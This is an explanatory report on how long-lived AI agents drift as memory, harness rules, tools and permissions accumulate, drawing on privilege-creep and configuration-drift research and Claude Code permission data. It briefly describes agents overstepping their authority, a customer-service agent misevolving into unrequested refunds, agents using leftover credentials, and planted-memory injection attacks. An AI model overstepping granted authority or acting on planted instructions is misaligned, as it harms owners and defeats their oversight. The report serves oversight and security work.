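# Drift in long-lived AI agents as memory, tools and permissions accumulate

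## What a long-lived agent is and what counts as drift

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out with tools, for example by searching the web, running code, reading a mailbox or changing a database record. A long-lived agent keeps memory, credentials or both from one task to the next, over weeks or months. During that time, people connect it to more systems and give it more permissions, and its store of notes grows. Drift is the accumulated difference these changes make between the agent someone examined and approved and the agent now in use, as long as nobody has reviewed that difference as a whole.

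Many current agents hardly drift in this sense, because they keep almost nothing between conversations. According to *Springdrift* (2026), a proposal for software to run long-lived agents, an agent's software usually discards or heavily compresses the local context after each conversation, so the next one starts roughly where the last one started. This works for short tasks, but an agent that does a job for six months needs to remember last month's decisions and have lasting access to the systems where the work happens. Its memory and access can both change a great deal while the model itself stays the same.

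### The parts of an agent

The model consists of weights, numbers set by training, which stay fixed in an ordinary deployed agent until someone swaps in another model. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permission checks. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. Some engineers call the harness a "scaffold". Usage is loose enough that the model-hosting company Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), to clarify the terms.

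How much the harness matters became plain in the spring of 2026, when users of the coding agent Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

- On March 4 engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the interface look frozen.
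- On March 26 they shipped an efficiency measure that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent carried on with less and less record of why it had chosen what it was doing.
- On April 16 they added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

The models' API was unaffected throughout. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, blamed the harness rather than the models.

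Each of the three changes had gone through its own checks. The faulty clearing of old reasoning got past human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by staff. The word limits had passed weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation. Because the changes reached different users on different dates, Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The agent changed for companies that used Claude Code in those weeks, even though they had changed nothing themselves.

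### Memory

Agents store what they have learned in several ways, and the differences bear on whether anyone can later find out what changed.

The simplest form of memory is a text file. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge from one session to the next. People write the first kind, which holds instructions. The agent writes the second, recording what it decides is worth keeping, such as build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has noticed. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes load into every session. This kind of memory is on by default. A person can open and read the notes, which helps anyone who has to review the agent.

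Larger memories are usually kept in a searchable store. The software turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It also tags the entry with details such as the date and the task. When a new task arrives, the software fetches the entries closest to it in meaning. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), this remains the dominant form. Such a store is harder to review than a text file because an entry affects only the tasks whose wording retrieves it. Twenty test conversations could therefore miss a harmful entry in a store of several thousand.

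A third design rewrites memory in the background. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, saved items during a conversation, typically when the user gave a strong cue such as asking it to remember a July trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its replacement, a process that synthesises an up-to-date memory from many past conversations. After the trip, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This helps keep the memory current, but it also means the agent's memory can change between two conversations without anyone asking it to remember anything. The user sees a summary of the result.

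In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) also counts the active conversation and session-long stores as memory. Both end with the session, so only memory that outlasts it can accumulate over months.

### Tools, tokens and permissions

A tool is any outside function the agent can call. An integration is a lasting connection that lets the agent read from or act in another system, and it requires a credential. Integrations commonly use a standard called OAuth. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes how it works. The owner of the data approves a request instead of sharing a password, and an authorisation server issues an access token, a credential with a stated scope (what it allows) and lifetime. The agent's software presents the token each time it requests something from the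 other system. Access tokens expire, but the software can often use a second token, called a refresh token, to get new ones. The connection then lasts until the refresh token stops working or the user revokes the application, which the tutorial *Refresh Tokens* notes can happen at any time. A standing permission is one that stays in force between tasks until someone removes it.

Scopes can be coarser than the job. Google offers one Gmail scope for reading mail and another for sending it, but the scope for managing drafts also covers sending, and there is no scope for drafts alone. A program that writes drafts for a person to approve therefore holds a token with which it could send them itself. Only the harness holds it back. What such an agent can actually do is the overlap of two sets, the actions its token allows and the actions its harness lets through:

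effective permissions = token scope ∩ harness rules

Either set can grow, and a review that looks only at tokens will miss growth in the harness rules.

Instructions in a memory file, such as "never push directly to main", also limit an agent, but less strictly. Anthropic says that Claude treats these files as context, whereas the software enforces permission settings whatever the model decides. An owner who writes "ask before sending" in the notes is making a request to the model, and has to set a rule in the software to make sure the agent asks.

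### Agent state and the definition of drift

Put together, these parts make up the agent state at time t:

S(t) = (model, harness, memory, tools, permissions)

The code that checks permissions is part of the harness, and the list of what that code allows is part of the permissions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses similar notation. It describes a self-improving agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), for model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task, the agent updates itself by the rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where τ is the record of the steps it took and r is the feedback it received. θ has no term for permissions because the paper is about changes an agent makes to itself from its own experience, and permissions mostly come from people. A deployed agent is changed both by its own experience and by people, and its vendor can also alter the harness or the model.

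The assessed state, S(0), is the state examined at the last approval. Drift is an unreviewed difference between S(t) and S(0), and it comes in two forms. State drift is a difference in any of the five parts. Behaviour drift is a difference in what the agent does when given the same request. If P(a | x, S) is the probability that an agent in state S takes action a when it receives request x, behaviour has drifted when P(a | x, S(t)) differs from P(a | x, S(0)) by enough to matter. This definition needs a threshold because almost any new note will change some probability slightly.

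An agent's state can drift without changing its behaviour, but its behaviour should not drift while its state stays the same, provided that x includes everything the tools return and S includes everything that shapes the agent. So if an agent begins to answer a fixed request differently, beyond its normal variation from run to run, some unrecorded part of its state has changed. Claude Code's users faced this situation in March.

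Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, directly tested whether a change in an agent's state changes its behaviour. They gave eight models memories of a user's temperament, such as thrift or impatience, and then set tasks to which it should have been irrelevant. With those memories, the models chose worse settings for their tool calls at rates between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The team had refined its 105 scenarios over several rounds as a stress test, so the rates show how much an irrelevant preference can affect a tool call but are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

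An invented example makes the definitions easier to handle. A company puts an office assistant into service in January, examines it, and approves it.

| Month | What happens | Part of S(t) that changes |
|---|---|---|
| January | The assistant reads a shared mailbox and drafts replies for a person to send | None: this is S(0) |
| March | It gains a memory file and access to the calendar | Memory, tools, permissions |
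| May | It gains a connection to the customer database | Tools, permissions |
| July | It gains the right to send mail unapproved | Permissions |
| September | It gains "temporary" access to finance files, which nobody removes | Tools, permissions |
| October | The company replaces its model | Model |

Even if someone with the authority to approve each of these steps did so at the time, the assistant has still drifted, because nobody has compared its state in October with its state in January or asked whether a program that reads mail from strangers should be able to open finance files and send mail unsupervised. If the company examined the whole assistant in November and approved it again (a re-certification), the November state would become the new S(0), and drift would be measured from there.

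The July step may not involve a new token if the assistant has held one that covers sending since January. The memory file can change a little on any working day, while the other changes in the table each happen on a particular date. From October, a new model reads notes in that file that an old one wrote.

### What drift is not

In December the mailbox fills with complaints about late deliveries, and the assistant writes more apologies. The requests have changed, but P may not have, so a count of apologies can't show whether the agent has drifted. A probe can help test this. It is a fixed test request given to the agent on different dates, several times on each date because model outputs vary between runs. Inputs can also become part of the agent's state. If the assistant makes a note of a complaint in December, that note is part of its state in January.

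Agents can also stray from their objective within one long session, which researchers call goal drift. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) distinguishes long-horizon agents, which may work for days on one objective and then stop, from persistent agents, whose state survives the end of a task and shapes later activity. Shkolnikov argues that persistence carries risk even when the internal model is fixed, because the agent still accumulates memory and alters the surroundings that supply its later inputs. The paper's experiment, on a simulated "bacteria bot" with twenty parameters, did not test persistence across tasks.

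As a rough test, if odd behaviour disappears in a fresh session, it was not part of the agent's lasting state. By that standard, *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) does not study drift, despite its title. It measures how often agents overstep their authority during a multi-step task. For most of the models, when a task had led to an overstep once, it did so in roughly 83 to 86% of repeated runs. That looks like a steady trait of the agent, which an earlier assessment could have caught.

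Planted memories are more closely related to drift. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, the agent saves it, and it takes effect weeks later. Chu puts such attacks in a class where the payload enters persistent memory in one session and does harm in another. A separate class covers harmful behaviour that emerges from accumulated exposure, with no payload or triggering event. A planted note does make S(t) differ from S(0), so comparing the states may well reveal it. But the cause is different, and someone auditing for a planted note looks for one bad entry, whereas in ordinary drift every entry may be accurate and well meant.

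A new entry can count as state drift whether or not it is true. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory drift" to mean stored knowledge that gradually departs from the facts, for instance because the agent summarises its own summaries. A correct new note in the assistant's file therefore counts as state drift until someone reviews it, but not as memory drift.

Intended learning is the hardest of these to separate from drift because it works through the same mechanisms. If the assistant learns from corrections that the firm ends its emails with "Kind regards", it is using the memory file as intended. Shao and colleagues give an unwanted example, in which a customer-service agent notices in its records that refunds go with good ratings and begins to offer refunds that no one has asked for. They call such cases "misevolution", meaning self-improvement that deviates in unintended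 ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes, even without an attacker. Misevolution is defined by its outcomes, whereas drift depends on whether anyone has reviewed the change. If the people who approved the assistant examined it with its memory switched on and agreed that it should pick up house style, then learning to write "Kind regards" falls within what they reviewed, but learning to offer unrequested refunds does not. Someone still has to read the file or test the agent to find out which kind of lesson it has learned.

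### Three hard cases

If the assistant were given January's requests again at the end of September and answered exactly as it did in January, this would still be state drift under the definition. In January the assistant could not open a finance file or mail it to a customer, so those requests could not test whether it would. Ordinary mistakes can also do more harm now, because a misaddressed draft goes out instead of waiting for a person who might catch it. An agent can therefore drift a long way without behaving any worse.

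The next case is new behaviour that the owner wanted. Since July the assistant has sent mail by itself, at the owner's request. But the owner may have wanted this without checking what it does in combination with everything else. When the assistant received the right to send, it already had a database connection and four months of notes. If the owner looked at all of that before agreeing, July becomes the new S(0) and there is no significant drift. If the owner only ticked a box, the sending is still wanted, but the owner has not reviewed the combination. The Claude Code episode is a reason to take a missing review seriously. Anthropic wanted shorter waits and shorter answers, tested for side effects, and still got some it did not want.

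In the last case, an assessment can stop holding without any drift, because the company changes while the agent stays the same. Suppose the assistant has not changed since January, but in June the firm starts routing legal complaints to the shared mailbox. S(t) equals S(0), so there is no drift, but the January assessment may no longer hold because the people who carried it out did not consider legal complaints.

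In a borderline variant of this case, the assistant's permission to read a folder stays the same, but another department starts saving payroll data there. This counts as a substantial change only if the company records what the agent can reach rather than the names of its permissions. Reach is the better thing to record because it determines the most harm the agent could do. However, a log of changes to the agent will not show the new access, because nobody changed the agent.

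### Rath's "agent drift"

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses the phrase "agent drift" in a narrower sense, to mean a progressive decline in behaviour, decision quality and coordination over long sequences of interactions, chiefly in systems where several agents work together. It names three kinds. In semantic drift, outputs move away from the original intent, as when a financial analyst agent shifts from the language of risk to the language of opportunity. In coordination drift, agents stop working well together. In behavioural drift, they take up strategies that they did not use at first. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* cites *Agent Drift* for the idea that accumulated biases in memory can pull an agent away from its instructions.

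To measure drift, Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted score from 0 to 1 built from twelve measures. Response consistency makes up 30% of the weight, tool use and coordination 25% each, and behavioural boundaries (output length, new kinds of error, human intervention) 20%. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and semantic drift affected nearly half of the agents by 600 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks successfully, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

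These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents. Rath modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The limitations section obscures this by referring to "observation windows" of up to 18 months and to data that "derives from enterprise applications in financial services". The 18 months are simulated time, and the largest group of workflows was general office automation. The figures therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how common drift is or how soon it starts.

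The index could still be useful on real agents, but its baseline is the agent's initial behaviour, whether or not anyone had judged that behaviour acceptable. Some of its measures, such as how often the agent calls each tool, also compare periods without holding the requests fixed, so a busy December would lower the score of an agent that had not changed.

Rath is right that agents can drift without retraining, and the Claude Code episode is much stronger evidence for this than the simulation. In the simulation, workflows with long-term memory retained 21% more of their stability score than those that relied on conversation history alone. This reassuring result deserves the same weight as the simulation's alarming ones.

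## Evidence from human accounts and computer configurations

Staff accounts and servers have had far longer to drift than any AI agent, because companies have managed accounts for decades and often keep servers running for years. Staff accounts collect permissions their holders no longer need, which security specialists call privilege creep. Servers come to differ from the records of how they should be set up, which administrators call configuration drift. Many of the people who manage these accounts and servers now decide what agents can access, using the same tools and habits, so the older evidence is a sensible place to start.

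### How privilege creep works

Suppose an accounts clerk moves to another job in the same firm and can't open a program the new job requires. The clerk complains, and someone grants the permission that day. The clerk can also still write cheques, as the old job required, but nobody mentions this because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Shen, Shan and Zhou note in *Multiview* that users tell administrators when a system refuses their requests, but rarely notice or complain about permissions they should not have. Someone asks for almost every permission that is granted, but usually nobody asks for one to be removed.

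Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, in *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, use a similar clerk to explain why leftover permissions matter. The clerk is promoted but keeps the right to write cheques to help out at busy times. If the new job includes the right to edit and delete the records of cheques, the clerk can now take money and remove the evidence. Each permission was granted for a good reason, but nobody approved the dangerous combination of the two.

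A small model shows how far this can go. Assume that a job always needs N permissions but that the list keeps changing. Each month administrators grant g new permissions, and g old ones fall out of use. If administrators also remove a fraction r of the unneeded permissions each month, the number of unneeded ones, u, follows

u(t+1) = u(t) + g − r·u(t)

The number of unneeded permissions stops growing when monthly removals match monthly additions, or r·u = g. The account then holds N + g/r permissions, of which g/r are unneeded. With four grants a month and a monthly removal rate of 5%, the unneeded permissions level off at 80 and take a little over a year to get halfway there. The table uses four grants a month throughout, and all its figures are invented for illustration.

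| How permissions leave the account | Unneeded permissions in the long run |
|---|---|
| Nobody removes any | No limit: 48 after one year, 240 after five |
| Administrators remove 5% of them each month | 80 |
| Administrators remove 25% of them each month | 16 |
| A yearly review removes 40% of them | 120 just before each review, 72 just after |
| A half-yearly review removes 40% of them | 60 just before each review, 36 just after |
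| Each permission expires after three months unless the holder still needs it | At most 12 |

Frequent reviews can work as well as more careful but less frequent ones. Just before each review, an account has 60 unneeded permissions whether the reviews are half-yearly and catch 40% of them or yearly and catch 80%. Expiry does better than any of the reviews in the table because permissions lapse unless someone renews them, and the person who needs a permission has a reason to renew it.

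The model assumes that every unneeded permission is equally likely to be removed, which is optimistic for real organisations. Old permissions are harder to judge because the people who knew what they were for have moved on. If r falls as permissions age, the total may never level off. The studies below did not count permissions on the same accounts over several years, so they provide no values for g or r. They are much more useful for understanding why administrators grant too many permissions and remove too few.

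### What administrators do when someone cannot get in

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu and colleagues, 2017) examined how administrators respond when a system denies access to someone who should have it. A correct fix lets that person in and keeps everyone else out. The study covered 486 real cases, some from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026). In 38.1% of cases, the fix granted too much access and left a security hole, according to *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023).

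That percentage covers only problems that people discussed in public. Administrators rarely post about problems they fix quickly, so the percentage among all access problems is probably lower. The way these mistakes arise probably generalizes better than the figure. Xu and colleagues trace many of them to trial and error. An administrator sees a refusal, then loosens one setting at a time and has the user retry until the user gets in, without checking who else can now get in. Xu's team puts much of the blame on software that gives administrators too little information about why it refused a request.

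In one case, a user could not download a video from a file server, and the log recorded only that permission was denied. The file's name matched a pattern on a list of forbidden files, so the safe fix was to change that pattern. The administrator could not see this and guessed at several fixes, some of which gave other people access to the server. Online advice can make the problem worse. When someone asked about the Apache web server refusing access, the answer with the most votes was to turn off its access control entirely.

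Administrators make far fewer insecure fixes when logs give more detail about denied access. In their logging study, Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, between 14% and 65% of the places in the code that refuse access wrote nothing to the log under default settings. The team built a tool that adds the missing details and asked 32 administrators to solve six real problems. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages.

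The same researchers got a similar result with Multiview, a program that lists several possible fixes when access is refused and shows what access each would allow. Eleven professionals and nine graduate students worked on five problems. Of their fixes, 44% were insecure without the program's report, compared with 2% with it. In one task, a student volunteer needed to read a single year's university applications. Four of the ten participants who worked on it without the report added the volunteer to the group of admissions officers, who could also open financial records.

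In both experiments the researchers were testing their own tools, on problems that had a tempting bad fix. The differences are still too large to dismiss. They suggest that carelessness is not the main cause of excessive grants, since similar people grant narrowly when the software shows which permission is missing. Independent confirmation would help, because much of this work comes from one circle of researchers. Xu and Zhou also co-wrote *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which reports that administrators often do not test changes to access settings, or test them by hand in an ad hoc way. Busch and colleagues, who work elsewhere, analysed 316 posts about securing computer systems and also found access control among the hardest parts of the job.

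### Permissions that outlive the job

Field studies of large organisations suggest that people seldom revoke excessive permissions, even though revoking them after a month would limit the damage.

Sinclair and colleagues visited retail and investment banks for their 2007 paper and spent three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank. Staff there often moved between departments, and the large banks had thousands of information systems. Nobody could easily say what access a newcomer needed, so a common solution was to copy the permissions of whoever in the department had the most, which gave the newcomer everything that person had accumulated. IT staff joked that they could trace someone's career by reading their permissions, because these rarely shrank on promotion or transfer. Bank staff also gave examples in which 50 to 90% of the people with access to a given data store no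 longer needed it. Insiders chose these examples, so the figures can't be used to estimate the average across banks.

In *Access Control In and For the Real World*, Sinclair (2013) drew on 52 participants from four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and called access control practice at the time "dysfunctional at best".

Permissions become outdated partly because the people who know what access others should have often cannot change it. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access at two universities and three non-profit organisations, mostly to doors and sometimes to files. Department heads and their assistants knew who should have access but could not see the settings. The administrators who could see them relied on others to report changes, and six described relevant staff changes that nobody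 had told them about. One administrator tried to solve this by sending every department a monthly list of who had access, but two recipients read the lists only once or twice a year.

Exceptions caused particular trouble. Ralf, who ran a network, gave each project group a shared folder. Sometimes two members wanted a private folder inside it, and he disliked agreeing because such exceptions are hard to manage and easy to forget. Four of the administrators tried to ban exceptions altogether.

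Some of the organisations had automated the removal of access. At one university, the swipe-card system took its data from the registrar, so people who left lost their access without anyone having to ask. David entered temporary staff with an end date. This worked well, except that departments occasionally forgot to tell him about a change of plan and someone was locked out. Expiry moves the burden onto people who still need access, even when the mistake is someone else's.

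Failing to remove access occasionally leads to very large losses. Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them and kept access rights from the earlier job. They also cite a study of 49 attacks by insiders, in which 59% of the attackers were former employees and 43% still had authorised access at the time. Because the study covers only attacks, it doesn't measure how often leftover access leads to one, and in most cases such access presumably does no harm.

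Organisations tolerate excess permissions partly because removing them can interrupt work. Kern, Baumer and colleagues, in *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, interviewed specialists at five companies and two consultants who had worked for about 60 more. Keeping the business running came first at every company. When in doubt, the people in charge of access often chose to leave someone with too many permissions rather than risk stopping their work. People who change departments also tend to keep doing some of their old work for a while, so removing their old permissions on the day of the move would be a mistake, but someone must then remember to remove them later.

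Strict access controls also cause problems. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, starts from the observation that the people who decide on security often don't see problems with access. An administrator who removes a lot of access may therefore hear few complaints because staff have found a way around the controls.

### What periodic reviews achieve

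The standard remedy is a periodic access review, in which a manager or system owner goes through a list of who can do what and removes access that is no longer needed. Two widely used sets of rules require it. Since version 4.0, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card data, has required a review of all user accounts and their privileges at least every six months, and management has to acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, also calls for these reviews but lets each organisation choose how often. Auditors can confirm that a review took place and was signed much more easily than they can confirm that the signer thought about each entry.

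At the investment bank that Sinclair and colleagues studied, an access review cut most employees' active permissions by 30 to 50%. The bank was finishing the review, which covered every application that fell under Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law on company accounts. Staff were first invited to give up access voluntarily, and together they gave up 15% of their access to whole applications. According to the bank's technologists, people did not want to worry about programs they never used. Their managers were also about to review their access, so giving some up could only reflect well on them.

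Many employees then could not do their work. Some had not recognised a permission from its description, or did not know that the green button on their screen launched the application named on the form. Others gave up a program without realising that a second program depended on it. The 30 to 50% therefore includes permissions that people needed, and the bank could not say how much safer the review had made it.

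The organisation also kept changing during the review, with one group of 3,000 people going through 1,000 structural changes in a few months. To finish, the reviewers had to work from a frozen copy of the records, which they updated a few times. In the model, a review like this lowers u once but does not change g, so unneeded permissions start to build up again the next day.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* reports that reviewers revoke few permissions, and attributes this to the poor usability of the reviews. Several specialists told Kern and colleagues that the managers responsible often see the task as "penalty work", and that nobody could make them do it without pressure from regulators. At worst, the managers confirm every permission without looking.

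Kern and colleagues had access to the records of a large financial company, where 7,344 users held 3.67 million permissions, or about 500 each. Roles, which are named bundles of permissions for a type of job, give a reviewer fewer lines to check. But the reviewer then has to approve each bundle without necessarily knowing what is in it, and some permissions have only a number for a name. Almost a third of the permissions were redundant, meaning that the same person held the same permission by more than one route, so removing one route would leave the access in place.

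Reviewers also face the imbalance that produced the excess access. If they remove access a colleague needs, the colleague will complain within the hour, but they will probably never hear about unneeded access they approve. A busy manager who can't tell which access is needed is therefore safer approving the whole list, even though this defeats the purpose of the review.

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who review access permissions. They concluded that reviewers need to see each permission alongside the person who holds it, that person's job and other permissions, and the history of the policy. To improve reviews, they designed an interface that shows this information and compared it with two commercial systems in a test with 340 participants. Reviews became more efficient in five of seven tasks, but accuracy improved in only one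 task and got worse in another.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* tested whether a form's default selection affects reviewers' decisions. It divided 102 people into three groups and had each person judge 160 permissions. One group's form had "accept" already selected, another's had "reject", and the third had no default. People revoked more permissions when "reject" was the default, though they did not follow it blindly. The number of permissions kept after a review therefore depends partly on the form's design. However, the participants did not have to answer to a colleague who could no longer work, and fear of that is a large part of why real reviewers approve permissions.

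### Configuration drift

Settings other than permissions also drift. Imagine a company that sets up ten web servers from the same specification. In February one server fails, and an engineer edits a file by hand to get it running again. In April an update reaches only nine servers because the tenth is switched off for repair. In June someone raises the memory limit on two servers for a test and forgets to lower it. All ten still have the same specification, but an update that works on eight of them may now break the other two, and engineers will not find the reason in the written records.

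Records can also become outdated when nobody edits them. One administrator in the study by Bauer and colleagues kept an index card for each person, listing the keys they held. When someone changed a lock, nobody updated the cards. To find out whether a person could open a room, the administrator had to compare the key number on the card with the door's current number, which was in a separate file.

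One remedy is to declare what state each machine should be in and have a program correct it repeatedly. Mark Burgess began writing such a program, CFEngine, in 1993 and described it in *A Site Configuration Engine* (1995). An administrator specifies results instead of commands, such as which user must own a file or which service must be running. The program checks each item and changes only what differs. Running it again on a correct machine changes nothing, so it can run every hour. A manual edit to a declared setting lasts until the next run. Administrators call this process convergence because machines in different conditions move towards the same state.

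Convergence covers only what somebody declared, so a forgotten test account that the specification does not mention can remain for years while every check passes.

Steve Traugott and Lance Brown raised a deeper objection in *Why Order Matters* (2002). The tools that administer a computer run on that computer, so one change can alter how the next one works. Suppose one command installs a program along with a default settings file, and another edits that file. If the edit comes first, the installation may overwrite it. Two machines that received the same changes in a different order can therefore end up different, and Traugott and Brown argue that in general nobody can predict how without trying it. They conclude that the cheapest way to keep two machines identical is to apply the same changes to both in the same order. The second remedy is therefore to record every change in sequence and,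 when a machine's state is in doubt, wipe the machine and rebuild it from the record. A rebuild also removes things nobody thought to declare, such as the forgotten test account. A company cannot do this so freely with a machine that stores data it needs to keep.

The case for both methods rests mainly on reasoning and administrators' experience, and controlled comparisons are hard to find. There is better evidence that misconfiguration in general does harm. Busch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a third of system operators had experienced security incidents connected with misconfiguration, although drift is only one way a setting can become wrong.

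Kern and colleagues tested the effect of repeated correction on permissions at the financial company mentioned above. They set up six automatic checks for problems such as roles that nobody held and permissions that someone held twice. They deleted 590 of the 2,385 job-based roles because these had no members or no contents. After two rounds, the number of permission assignments had fallen by about 7%, and a measure of the system's overall complexity by almost 10%. The researchers could not consult the people responsible for the roles, so they simulated those people's answers, assuming that 80% of the proposals needing approval would be accepted. They expect reductions of this size only the first time, after which the checks should hold the level steady.

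This clean-up removed only duplicates and empty roles, so it simplified the records without taking access away from anyone. The team had no logs of which permissions people used, so it could not automatically find the unneeded ones. One of the six checks could even entrench privilege creep. If every member of a role held a certain permission, the check proposed adding it to the role. Adding a permission that everyone in a department had picked up by accident would give it to each newcomer as well. Correction towards a declared state depends on the declaration being right, and a declaration copied from present practice includes any drift that has already happened.

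### How far the comparison with agents holds

The main cause of privilege creep applies to agents as much as to people. When an agent fails at a task because it lacks a permission, its user has a reason to grant it, but a permission the agent doesn't need gives the user no reason to investigate. The findings on trial and error should also apply, because a bare "access denied" error is just as unhelpful when the account belongs to an agent. Granting a broad permission is then the quickest way to let the work continue, regardless of how users habitually handle such requests.

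Agents also lack some of the checks that limit creep in people's accounts. When an employee changes jobs or resigns, the personnel department usually knows, and an access system can draw on its records. An agent's job changes when someone edits its instructions or starts asking it for something else. Because agents don't resign, an agent's account can remain for years after the work it was created for has ended. The bank's employees handed back unused programs partly because they did not want the responsibility and partly because their managers were watching. Someone else has to start the removal of an agent's unused programs.

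The comparison is weakest for permissions that nobody needs. The expected harm from such a permission is roughly the chance that its holder will use it wrongly, multiplied by the damage that would result. For people, that chance is usually small. Sinclair and colleagues note that many bank employees may not know what they can open. Most have no reason to go looking, and those tempted to do so risk their jobs. A company that leaves a clerk with 80 unneeded permissions is relying on the chance of misuse staying small.

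An agent typically starts each task with a list of its tools and chooses those that seem likely to help. It can open hundreds of files in the time a person needs to open one. If the usual method fails, it may try another that its permissions happen to allow, without ill intent and without knowing that the permission was a leftover. Some leftover permissions will go unused, as the clerk's did, for instance when the agent's software has no tool that uses them. But an agent that can run its own code may be able to use a credential directly. An amount of excess permission that companies tolerate on staff accounts may therefore not be tolerable for an agent.

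On the other hand, it is much easier to find out which permissions an agent needs than which ones an employee needs. The bank found out by removing many of its employees' permissions and waiting for complaints. An agent's owner can copy the agent, remove half the copy's permissions, and run last month's tasks in a test environment to see which ones fail. The harness can also record every tool call, which supplies the usage data that Kern and colleagues lacked, and the owner can then list every permission the agent has not used for three months. A few of these will still be necessary, such as access to a system that matters only when the annual accounts are due, and neither last month's tasks nor three months of logs would reveal this. Letting permissions expire and making them easy to renew handles such cases better than guessing. Expiry also causes less trouble than it did for David's temporary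 staff if the agent can pause until someone renews the permission, though a pause in an overnight job may go unnoticed until morning.

The remedies for configuration drift suit an agent's permissions and tools well. In the earlier example, the office assistant's owner could keep a file stating that the assistant may only read the shared mailbox and the calendar. Each night a program could compare the assistant's actual permissions with the file and remove any extras. The "temporary" access to finance files would then have disappeared within a day, unless someone had added it to the file, where colleagues could see it and ask about it. The check would still miss changes the vendor makes to the model or the harness, and the payroll data that another department saves in a permitted folder.

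An administrator with ten servers can also compare them to find one that differs from the rest. A company with only one AI office assistant has no others to compare it with, so it would need to keep a copy of the assistant from when it was last approved.

Memory fits the comparison badly. Nobody can specify in advance what an agent's notes should contain, because the notes are meant to record things nobody knew at the start. Traugott and Brown's point about order applies more strongly here, since an agent's notes affect what it does next and therefore what notes it writes later. Two copies of the assistant that were identical in January could hold different notes by June if they handled the same mail in a different order. They could differ even if the order were the same, because a model's outputs vary from run to run. Rebuilding the assistant from a clean state would remove the drift along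 with everything useful it had learned, while keeping its memory file would restore any drift the file contains.

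## How AI agents come to hold standing permissions

People widen an agent's credentials and harness rules during ordinary work, usually to finish one task, and the extra permission can remain long after that task is done. Good usage figures for harness rules are available from one product, Claude Code. Credentials are harder to count, and most evidence about them comes from older software accounts and from incidents.

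### Rules that replace a prompt

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file. A user who has repeatedly approved the same test command may select "don't ask again", and Claude Code then runs matching commands without asking. Users can also add rules to a settings file that allow commands in advance.

The scope of a rule matters more than the number of rules. A rule for one code formatter lets the agent run that formatter. The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets it run any command that starts with "python" in the Bash shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Python is a general programming language, so the agent can use it to delete files, send data over the network or start other programs. A user who adds this rule to avoid approving each test script therefore lets the agent do almost anything the user's own account can do on that computer.

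Such rules are common, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a Bash allow-rule by hand, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The post reports that 5% had rules that allow any shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of users whose rules allow nearly anything could therefore be about 48% or about 24%. Sixty-two percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

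Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

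Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default, while 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". This loss of attention under repeated prompts is called approval fatigue.

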